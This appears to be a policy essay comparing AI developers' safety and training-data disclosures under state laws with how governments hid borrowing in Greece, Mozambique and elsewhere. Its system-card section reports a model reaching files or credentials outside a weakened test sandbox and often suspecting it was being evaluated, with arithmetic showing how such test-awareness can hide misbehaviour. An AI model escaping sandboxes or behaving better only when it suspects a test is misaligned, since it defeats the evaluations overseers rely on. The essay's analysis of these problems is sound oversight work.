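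That is a weaker excuse for not saying what a company will do. Suppose one company promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Another promises not to release any model that beats a named group of experts on a particular test until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. The second company may have chosen the wrong test, but a reader can tell whether it kept its promise. To judge the first, a reader would have to rely on the company's own opinion of what was appropriate. Either promise satisfies the laws, which also let developers leave some information out, and that is a further problem.

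### What an outsider can check in a system card

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it introduced in November 2026, contains several kinds of claim that are typical of recent system cards. One test used a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. An earlier model, Mythos 5, had done so in 39%. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

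How far an outsider can check such claims depends on the kind of claim:

- **Scores on public tests.** Anyone with access to the model can run the same questions, although the score may depend on how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. It is harder to tell whether the questions were in the training data, in which case the model may have memorised the answers.
- **The 3.1% figure.** An outsider could build a similar sandbox and see whether the model breaks out. To reproduce Anthropic's number, they would need the same scenarios and the same rules for what counts as a breach.
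- **The fall from 39%.** This is informative only if Anthropic gave both models equally tempting chances to break out. A reader needs to know what changed between the tests, much as a reader of a budget needs to know whether the ministry has redefined a category of spending.
- **The low risk rating.** This is a judgement that combines many results, some of them confidential. A reader can see whether the argument makes sense, but only someone with access inside the company can examine all the evidence.

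A system card can also mislead when every figure in it is correct. Modern models often write out their reasoning before acting, and this reasoning sometimes mentions that the situation looks like a test. This happened more often with Mythos 5.2 than with other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

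Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate will be:

**0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.3%**

If the model rarely suspects a test when customers are using it, the true rate in everyday use will be close to 10%. The developer would then have understated the problem by a factor of about four, despite reporting its result honestly. Puerto Rico's mayors created the same difficulty for their auditors by reducing corruption only around the time of an expected audit.

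A model can mention that it may be in a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better. Testers can look for an effect by making scenarios more realistic, or by comparing cases in which the model voices suspicion with cases in which it does not. When suspicion is this common, there are few cases without it to use in the comparison. A useful system card would therefore report how often the model suspected a test alongside each safety result, and explain how the developer allowed for this.

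### California's training-data law

AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, has applied since January 2026 and offers early evidence of what companies publish when a law requires disclosure but leaves the detail to them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe how legislators weakened the bill before it passed. Supporters argued that Californians could not make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data they were trained on. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators then changed the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

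The law still lists what a summary must cover, including the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The three companies whose first documents Shen and colleagues examined took different approaches:

- OpenAI posted a short document saying that it uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which AI models or other software generate.
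- Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.
- Anthropic posted the most detailed document, which tried to address every item in the law and described some of its methods for acquiring and processing data.

A novelist could not find out from any of the three documents whether a developer had used a particular book. Google's statement is true of so many products that a reader learns almost nothing from it about any one of them.

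xAI instead sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. It also complained that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, so that competitors would be the ones to benefit. The other companies' documents make the trade-secret argument look weaker, because it is hard to see what a rival could learn from OpenAI's list. But if the law requires much more than OpenAI published, xAI's concern is more serious and OpenAI may not have complied. Nobody can settle this from the phrase "high-level summary" alone.

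Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in such laws, each leaving a gap between what legislators want and what they get. One of these, the specification gap, is between a law's goal and the information it requires. The table applies their analysis to four questions a reader might have.

| Reader's question | What AB 2013 requires | What a useful answer would take |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use any personal data? | A statement of whether the datasets include it | The same statement, with a regulator able to inspect the data |
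| Did it train on my book? | A statement of whether the datasets include copyrighted material | A way to search the training data for a particular work |
| Does the data represent people like me? | A summary of the sources | A large random sample of the data, or all of it |
| Did the people who labelled the data get fair pay? | Nothing specific | Details of who did the work and what they earned |

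With a search tool, the novelist could get an answer without the developer publishing the whole dataset, but Shen and colleagues found no law that requires one. The tool would be expensive to build and might reveal how a company trains its models. It would also need a rule for what counts as a match, since a developer might have used a translation or a paraphrase.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can make companies do. American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, are a discouraging precedent. When the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. Federal regulators later stopped checking products at random, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court orders against misleading labels.

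AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A private plaintiff would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that the company used their work. A company that admits in detail to using copyrighted books may invite lawsuits that cost far more than the penalty for saying too little, so the law gives developers a financial reason to be vague.

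A regulator would also struggle to prove that a summary was false. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a sentence of it, so its failure to reproduce the book doesn't show that the book was absent from its training data. Liu and others found that a model may also complete a passage word for word even though that passage was not in its training data. Testing a model from outside therefore cannot reliably confirm or disprove what its developer says about the data, so someone has to inspect the data itself.

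The impact gap is the gap between accurate information and better conduct. If every capable model has learned from most of the internet, a customer who objects has no alternative. Companies may also change what they report rather than what they do. After American food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring sesame than for leaving it off the label. An AI developer could similarly say that its data "may include" every sensitive category, which would protect the company without informing the reader. Google's statement already uses this wording for copyrighted material.

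Shen and colleagues wrote soon after the law took effect and looked at only a few documents, so their evidence on vague disclosure is stronger than their evidence on impact, which comes mostly from other industries. They recommend a standard format, a single place to publish, and an agency with the money to enforce the rules. The EU has already done part of this with a template for its own summaries of training data. A template makes blank answers obvious and lets journalists and researchers compare developers, but it cannot show whether the answers are true.

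## How do governments follow disclosure rules and still hide what matters?

Governments usually hide borrowing by moving it where the rules do not count it. Each published figure can then be correct under the rules even though the total is misleading. Researchers can find some of the hidden borrowing by comparing a government's deficit with the growth of its debt. After the EU began enforcing deficit limits, the two diverged, mostly in countries whose budgets were hard to read. In Greece and Mozambique, the public suffered badly once the true figures came out.

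### Ways to make the figures look better

A government runs a deficit when it spends more than it collects in a year. It can shrink the deficit by cutting spending or raising taxes, but both are unpopular. *Accounting Devices and Fiscal Illusions* (Irwin, 2012), written for the IMF, surveys how governments reduce the reported deficit without doing either.

One method is to spend through a body outside the budget. After German reunification, a holding company called the Treuhandanstalt took over East Germany's state industries and built up debts. When the federal government took on those debts in 1995, public debt rose by more than 6% of GDP, according to *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006). Germany's statistical office wanted to count the debts in the deficit too, but the finance minister objected, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, agreed with the minister.

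A government can also pay a loss-making company and record the payment as an investment. Buying shares does not add to the deficit, because the government gets an asset in return. In 2002, an election year, Eurostat challenged Portugal over €7.4 billion in subsidies to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro. The government had classified regular payments to cover losses as share purchases, and then refused to give Eurostat information about them (Alt, Lassen and Wehner, 2014, *It Isn't Just about Greece*).

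One-off transactions bring in money now but create costs later. Suppose a company gives the government €10 billion in pension assets, and the government promises the company's staff pensions worth €10 billion. The government is no richer, but its deficit falls by €10 billion if it can count the assets as revenue and leave out the promise (Irwin, *Disappearing Deficits*, 2012). France made a deal like this when it part-privatised France Télécom. Eurostat accepted the payment as revenue in 1996, although many members of its advisory committee objected. One participant in the debates over such rulings later wrote that "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it" (quoted in Koen and van den Noord, *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, 2004).

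Governments can also make promises that do not count as debt. A government that wants a hospital can have a private company build it and agree to cover the company's costs over 20 or 30 years. This lowers the deficit at first and raises it later. Such partnerships can be worthwhile if the company builds or runs the hospital more efficiently, so using one doesn't prove that a government is hiding anything. Guarantees are even less visible. If a government guarantees a €100 million loan to an airline with a one-in-five chance of failing, it can expect to lose up to €20 million, but a budget that records only cash will show no loss unless the airline fails.

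When a rule applies to the planned budget, a government can satisfy it with an optimistic forecast. A state that must balance its budget can predict unusually high revenue, approve spending to match, and discover the shortfall after the year has begun. Koen and van den Noord list overestimated revenue among the devices that American states used after the recession of the early 2000s. It is hard to prove that a forecast was dishonest, because honest forecasts are often wrong too.

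Late publication keeps accurate information from people until they can no longer use it. Alt and colleagues cite research showing that governments were more likely to revise a deficit upwards if they had first published it in a pre-election year. The worse figure came out after people had voted. Martínez Oriol and Ferreira note that many governments also publish their plans but withhold the data on actual spending.

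Finally, a government can publish data in a form that people can't use. In *Openwashing by Architecture*, Peixoto (2026) used an AI tool to query the open budget data of an unnamed Latin American country. The tool quickly produced neat charts of one oversight body's budget, but the data covered only about a fifth of the body's true funding, and nothing in the dataset indicated that the rest was missing. The finance ministry's website showed fuller figures in interactive charts, but users could not extract the detailed data. Peixoto does not claim that anyone designed the system to mislead, but it would mislead a journalist in a hurry even if no one intended it to.

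### Comparing deficits with debt

A government that runs a deficit normally borrows to cover it, so its debt should grow by about the same amount. Economists call any difference the stock-flow adjustment:

**Stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − reported deficit**

If a government's debt rises from 100 to 108 and it reports a deficit of 3, the adjustment is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the part of the increase that the deficit does not explain.

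The 5 could be a subsidy that the government recorded as a share purchase, as in Portugal. But there are also innocent explanations:

- The government may have borrowed to buy assets it expects to keep their value, such as shares for a public pension fund.
- If it owes money in dollars and its own currency falls, its debt rises in local terms without any new spending.
- It may record spending or revenue in one year but pay or receive the cash in another.
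- It may have sold bonds for less than it must repay. Von Hagen and Wolff give the example of a bond that raises €90 and promises €110 at the end. The full €110 counts as debt straight away, so the adjustment is 20 in the first year and −5 in each of the next four, as the interest enters the deficit.

Differences in timing and bond prices should cancel out over the years, and exchange rates should matter little unless a currency keeps falling. It is therefore more suspicious when debt keeps rising by more than the deficit for a long time. In the 15 countries then in the EU, this adjustment averaged 1.56% of GDP a year between 1981 and 2003. By 2003, Greece's debt was 43 percentage points of GDP higher than its past deficits implied. Finland's was 64 points higher, but Finland had put budget surpluses into assets instead of repaying debt, so a large adjustment does not by itself show concealment.

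It also misses some devices entirely, because it compares two figures that the government itself reports. If both figures leave out the same borrowing, they will match.

| Device | Effect on the reported figures | Does the adjustment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy recorded as a share purchase | Deficit too low; debt correct | Yes |
| Borrowing by a body outside the budget | Deficit and debt both too low | Only if the government takes over the debt without counting it in the deficit |
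| Payment for taking on pensions | Deficit temporarily lower; promise left out of debt | Only if the government keeps the assets rather than using them to repay debt |
| Public-private partnership | Deficit and debt both lower at first | Not usually |
| Secret loan or guarantee | Neither figure includes it | No |

Irwin therefore recommends watching several indicators. In the United States, for example, the main deficit measure mostly records cash, so it leaves out pensions that government employees have earned but not yet received. Another official measure, the net operating surplus, includes them.

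### What happened after Europe set a limit

The countries that planned to share the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debts below 60%. From 1998, the Stability and Growth Pact required them to keep meeting these limits or face possible penalties. Politicians and journalists paid far more attention to the deficit than to the debt, so a government could gain by borrowing in ways that added to the debt but not to the deficit.

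Von Hagen and Wolff tested whether governments did this. If stock-flow adjustments were just accounting noise, they should have been unrelated to deficits. The correlation was close to zero (−0.03) from 1980 to 1997 but −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, when countries with larger adjustments tended to report smaller deficits. In their main estimate, each extra percentage point of adjustment went with a deficit about a quarter of a point lower. The substitution was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy, which is when cutting spending hurts most.

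Some of this could be innocent. A country with a budget surplus may buy assets and so have both a low deficit and a large adjustment. But the result held when von Hagen and Wolff left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, where they knew this had happened. It also held without Greece, whose figures were unreliable. An honest mistake that understates the deficit also overstates the adjustment, but such mistakes should have produced a correlation before 1998 as well.

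Budget transparency seems to limit these practices. *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Transparency* (2012), an IMF working paper by Anke Weber, used data on 163 countries and found smaller adjustments in more transparent ones, though this is only a correlation. Changes in the value of assets and debts, and guarantees that governments had to honour, explained only part of the adjustments.

Alt and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they examined when the adjustments grew. They studied 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007 and found that adjustments grew as elections approached in the less transparent countries. At Greece's level of transparency, the lowest in the group, each year closer to an election added about 1% of GDP to the adjustment. The increase was about 0.5% at the level of Italy and Portugal, and it disappeared at roughly the level of the Netherlands. Adjustments also grew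 in recessions, again mainly where budgets were less transparent.

Eurostat published a detailed breakdown for only six of the countries. In those six, two items accounted for almost all of the election effect. The larger was the purchase of shares, which is where a disguised subsidy would appear. The other was goods and services that the government had received but not yet paid for.

The pact itself had a similar effect. In the least transparent countries, reported deficits fell after it took effect, but debt did not grow more slowly, according to the appendix to *It Isn't Just about Greece*. In the most transparent countries, the pact did not increase adjustments. These countries sometimes broke the deficit limit but generally did so openly. As in Alt and Lassen's earlier research, each country has a single transparency score, so other lasting differences between countries could explain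 part of the contrast.

In *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) question much of the research on these adjustments. They show that if a researcher calculates the adjustment by subtracting the budget balance instead of adding it, the result includes the deficit, so the two appear strongly related even if governments hide nothing. Across the EU, the correlation between the adjustment and the budget balance before interest payments was −0.77 with the wrong sign and −0.13 with the right one. They also found that correctly measured adjustments did not predict weaker budgets in later years.

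The warning does not undo the earlier findings, though it is useful. Von Hagen and Wolff and Alt and colleagues both used the right sign, and they tested whether governments hide current deficits, not whether adjustments predict future ones. The new paper also has a measurement problem, because it uses the change in the debt-to-GDP ratio, which economic growth lowers. If a country with a debt of 60 and a GDP of 100 runs a deficit of 3 while GDP grows to 105, its debt rises to 63, which is still 60% of GDP. The paper's formula would give an adjustment of about −2.9% of GDP, although the deficit explains all of the new debt. This probably accounts for much of the average of −2.4% that Alves and colleagues report. Von Hagen and Wolff avoided the problem by dividing the change in the debt itself by GDP.

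Work by Mike Seiferling, which Alves and colleagues cite, is a better challenge to Weber's result. Seiferling used more complete government balance sheets and found smaller adjustments and no link between them and transparency. The main evidence that transparency reduces concealment is therefore the pattern around elections, recessions and the introduction of the pact.

### Greece

Greece used several of these devices and also left some spending out of its accounts. From 2001, when it joined the euro, until 2007, it used currency swaps to hide a build-up of debt, as Irwin notes. In a normal swap, a government exchanges a debt in dollars or yen for one in euros at the market exchange rate. Greece used a more favourable rate, which made its debt look smaller. The bank had in effect lent Greece the difference, which it repaid through later payments under the swap.

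The first large correction came in 2004, when a newly elected government audited its predecessor's books. Greece was supposed to record military equipment when it was delivered. The authorities admitted that neither the finance ministry nor the statistical service had received information on deliveries since 1997, so most of the equipment bought with borrowed money had never entered the deficit. Eurostat added €8.7 billion to Greek spending for 1997 to 2003, about 1% of GDP a year. The largest omission was in 2000, an election year. The revisions also pushed the deficit above the 3% limit for 1999, one of the years that had qualified Greece for the euro.

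Greece suffered little when its false figures were exposed. It stayed in the euro, and investors kept lending to it at almost the same interest rate as to Germany.

The second correction was far more damaging. In April 2009, Greece told Eurostat to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. George Papandreou's government took office in October and announced that the deficit would be more than 12%. By November 2010, the official figure for 2009 was 15.4%. Concealment explained only part of the increase. The recession had also reduced tax revenue, and statisticians had begun to count some loss-making public companies as part of the government. But lenders could no longer tell what Greece owed, and they demanded much higher interest.

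In May 2010, Greece accepted €110 billion in emergency loans from other euro countries and the IMF, in return for deep spending cuts and tax rises. The economy eventually shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27% in 2013. Private bondholders lost more than half the face value of their bonds in 2012. Most of the harm fell on people who had no part in preparing the figures.

The prosecution that drew the most attention was that of Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist who took over Greece's statistical agency in 2010 and oversaw the final correction of the 2009 deficit figures. Greek prosecutors pursued several cases against him, including a charge of inflating the deficit, even though Eurostat had accepted the figures. In 2017, a court gave him a suspended sentence for publishing the figures without the approval of the agency's board. The European Court of Human Rights later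 found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. The case could deter other officials from correcting their governments' figures.

### Mozambique

Mozambique's borrowing was harder to detect because much of it appeared in neither the deficit nor the debt. In 2013 and 2014, three new state-owned companies, meant to patrol the coast, fish for tuna and maintain ships, borrowed about $2 billion, mainly through the Swiss bank Credit Suisse and the Russian bank VTB. The finance minister, Manuel Chang, signed government guarantees without parliament's approval, leaving taxpayers to repay the loans if the companies could not.

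The tuna company raised $850 million from international investors, so the public knew about that loan. The government hid the other two loans, together worth more than $1.1 billion, from parliament and the IMF. Comparing the official deficit with the official debt would not have revealed them.

The hidden loans came to light in the spring of 2016, when Mozambique's government was asking holders of the tuna bonds to accept new terms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the coastal patrol company had its own large loan, and the government then admitted to the IMF that it had guaranteed more than $1 billion in undisclosed debt. The lenders and the company that supplied the boats had known about these loans all along, but none of them had a duty to tell Mozambique's parliament.

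The IMF stopped lending, and a group of foreign donors suspended their payments to the government's budget. The currency fell sharply, economic growth dropped from almost 7% in 2015 to below 4% in 2016, and the country defaulted on its bonds in January 2017. The consultancy Kroll, which audited the loans, could not establish how the companies had spent $500 million, partly because officials refused to hand over documents. Kroll also estimated that the supplier had overcharged by about $700 million for boats and equipment. Two research groups, Mozambique's Centro de Integridade Pública and Norway's Chr. Michelsen Institute, put the total cost to the country at about $11 billion by 2019, several times the size of the loans. They estimated that the crisis had pushed nearly two million people into poverty.

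Several of those responsible were punished, unlike in Greece, although it took years and depended heavily on foreign courts. Three former Credit Suisse bankers pleaded guilty in the United States. In 2021, the bank agreed to pay American and British authorities about $475 million and to forgive $200 million of Mozambique's debt. A Mozambican court convicted 11 people in 2022, including a son of the former president. An American jury convicted Chang in 2024, and the judge sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison. American prosecutors had jurisdiction because the scheme defrauded American investors and sent money through American banks. Mozambique's citizens, who lost the most, had no comparable way to bring a case.

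### How officials adapt to auditors

Independent audits can catch what a government leaves out of its reports, but officials also learn what auditors look for and when. Puerto Rico's comptroller's office audits municipalities on a regular schedule and publishes the results. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compares municipalities whose audit reports came out shortly before an election with those whose reports came out afterwards. Mayors did not choose the timing, which was largely determined by the audit schedule.

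Audit reports published before an election found considerably less corruption, and the mayors in those municipalities were more likely to win another term. But the improvement was only temporary. The next round of audits found no less corruption in the same places, which suggests that the audits had not made mayors more honest. By rewarding clean reports, voters helped keep in office politicians who were good at responding to an audit.

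In Chile, agencies that had been audited held fewer auctions and gave more contracts directly to a supplier they had chosen. *Can Audits Backfire?* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017) compared agencies just above and just below a cut-off in the scoring system the national auditor used to decide which agencies to examine. The two groups were otherwise similar, but those just above the cut-off were much more likely to be audited.

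The auditor would have wanted the opposite, since an open auction lets rival firms compete and lets outsiders see how an agency picked the winner. But an auction has to follow many more rules than a direct contract, so auditors had more steps to check and were more likely to find a fault. Even an honest manager who wanted fewer complaints from the auditor would have learned to avoid auctions.

### When a penalty depends on a reported number

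Penalizing governments for a bad number gives them more reason to report a good one, whether or not anything has improved. A hypothetical example shows why a tougher penalty can increase concealment. Suppose a government's deficit is one percentage point over the limit. It can exceed the limit openly, cut the deficit or hide the excess, and it picks the option with the smallest expected loss of public support. It would lose 8 points by cutting the deficit. It would lose 20 points if caught hiding the excess, but the chance of being caught is 30%, so the expected loss is 6 points. If the penalty for exceeding the limit openly rises from below 6 points to above 6, the government will start hiding the excess.

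| Situation | Exceed openly | Cut | Hide | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 5 | 8 | 6 | Exceeds the limit openly |
| Strong penalty | 15 | 8 | 6 | Hides the excess |
| Strong penalty, 50% chance of discovery | 15 | 8 | 10 | Cuts the deficit |

The stronger penalty stops the open breach, but it doesn't make cutting more attractive than hiding. Only the higher chance of discovery does that. Von Hagen and Wolff used a fuller version of this reasoning, which fits Alt and colleagues' finding that the pact produced more concealment where budgets were harder to read. Alt and colleagues concluded that stricter limits would not help if outsiders still couldn't see what governments were doing, and that complicated rules could make matters worse.

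A larger penalty for misreporting would also work in this example. Since 2011, the EU has been able to fine euro countries for misrepresenting their deficit or debt, separately from any penalty for the deficit itself. It fined Spain almost €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had failed to report health spending. Irwin recommends audited accounts that include a balance sheet, and statisticians with the independence and authority to change the standards when governments find a new way around them. The Greek case suggests these statisticians also need protection from prosecution.

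## What can AI developers leave out while obeying the law?

A frontier developer can leave out a great deal. The state laws do not cover models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, and developers give officials information about internal models in confidence. Each developer also writes its own risk thresholds, can revise them, and decides what to redact. Governments have hidden borrowing in a similar way, by moving it where the rules do not count it. These gaps do not prove that any developer has used them to hide something. Most of the documented cases concern Anthropic, partly because it explains its decisions more fully than its rivals do. None of them proves that the company broke a disclosure law or set out to evade one.

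### Models below the computing threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed this on December 4 and added that some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes the later rounds of training. The state laws also count those rounds, so these models fall outside all three definitions of a frontier model.

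Most of a company's duties under SB 53 apply only to its models trained above the threshold. For its other models, the act's text in AGORA's database encourages developers to report critical safety incidents but doesn't require it. The table shows what California requires a large developer to report about each kind of model.

| | More than 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations or fewer |
|---|---|---|
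| Released | Public transparency report; confidential incident reports | Nothing |
| Used only inside the company | Confidential summaries of risk assessments; confidential incident reports | Nothing |

Anthropic seems to have published reports anyway. Outsiders have had to guess which models its statement covers, and one commenter on backslashN's post thought they probably included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If that is right, California's law did not cover Opus 4.6, yet Anthropic published both a system card for it and a separate report on the risk that it might sabotage the company's work. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic kept its models under the threshold to avoid disclosure, and cheaper training is commercially attractive in any case. But state law would still let the company publish less about such models in future. The EU's lower threshold would cover any that took more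 than 10^25 operations to train.

The gap will probably widen as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods then cut that to a third. An equally capable model would then take only 10^26, which does not exceed the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* also notes that regulations often don't count the computing behind methods such as distillation, in which a large model's outputs help to train a smaller one. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's computing and predicted its capabilities fairly well, but developers now use these other methods too. SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but it does not say whether the computing that went into a large model counts towards the total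 of a smaller one trained on its outputs.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Even if the rules cover that many models, they could still miss some of the most capable. In November, the Governor of California announced proposals for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, which would make the threshold less important.

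### Models that stay inside the company

The charts in Kaplan's article also gave outsiders a rare look at three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). None of the three state laws required Anthropic to tell the public that these models existed.

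A developer's public framework must cover internal use, and officials in all three states receive regular summaries of its risks. But SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment" of those risks, which covers assessments a developer has made but does not by itself oblige the developer to make one. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The EU's Code ties its main risk report to a model's release, so a developer may never have to write one for a model it uses only internally.

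The public therefore depends on what companies volunteer. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models. They cover every model it has released, but include an internal model only when Anthropic decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

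This goes well beyond what state law requires, but the company still chooses the measures. Kaplan's main chart shows pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made a model much better at hacking, the chart would not show it. Kaplan acknowledges this and also published broader capability scores.

### The developer's own categories, thresholds and tests

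Much depends on a developer's freedom to set its own thresholds, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows. The RSP, a voluntary framework that Anthropic first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that crossed a capability threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced that threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this had been the company's working definition of the next level up. If a model had crossed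 the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises one, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In August, the company reported that AI had sped up its research by slightly less than a factor of two. That figure is close enough to two that the choice of measure could determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

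Anthropic (2026) gave a scientific reason for its trouble with thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The company said it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

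The timing of another change looks more convenient. In May 2025, the same month it activated the security and misuse safeguards it called ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing a model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it, so readers could see that the standard had become easier to meet.

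Developers also control how thoroughly they test their models. Outsiders know about two lapses at Anthropic because the company reported them in a 2024 review of its own compliance. Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Without these, a model can look less capable than it is, though the company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. It also found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

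A company can also drop a whole category of risk. In its February rewrite of the RSP, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The change had limited legal effect because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with SB 53, which covers all three.

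Legislators deliberately let companies design their own risk practices under SB 53 because the companies have much of the expertise, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains.

### Rewriting a commitment

The February rewrite of the RSP attracted most attention for dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause. In earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

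Anthropic's main explanation was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Its example was RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND itself calls "currently not possible".

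The promise was always weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

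SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but this duty probably did not apply to the pause commitment. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that the RSP would remain voluntary. Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting the RSP anyway, on the day the new policy took effect. Even if the duty had applied, Anthropic could have dropped the commitment, because no official has to approve a justification.

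Any developer can put ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and modest ones in the separate framework that an attorney general can enforce. Breaking the voluntary promises would not in itself violate the law, though lying about them could, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. There is no evidence that Anthropic separated its documents for this purpose. The RSP came first, and the company said it wanted to be able to go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

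Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. Revisions can also tighten a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic had revised the February version four times.

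### Late and missing documents

Before the state laws, developers decided whether and when to publish a model's documentation. In 2025, Google delayed its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying the first release was experimental. In April of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

SB 53 weakens Google's explanation but not OpenAI's. The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model, unless it is sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation. A company might try to fit an "experimental" release into this exception, but that would be hard to defend if customers were using the model for everyday work. OpenAI's explanation would still hold for any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, because the law doesn't count such a model as a frontier model, however many people use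 it.

Developers have more room to delay reporting on updates. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides what is substantial. If a company updated a model every month and judged each change too small to report, customers could after a year be using a very different model from the one described in the transparency report. A stricter rule would compare each update with the last version the company had reported on, so that small changes added up.

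### What companies withhold, and why

Public safety is a good reason for a developer to withhold the details of a test, but seldom its overall result. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Publishing the exchange would give the same help to anyone who read it, but the developer could safely report that the model gave usable help with three steps out of ten. The same applies to a weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed.

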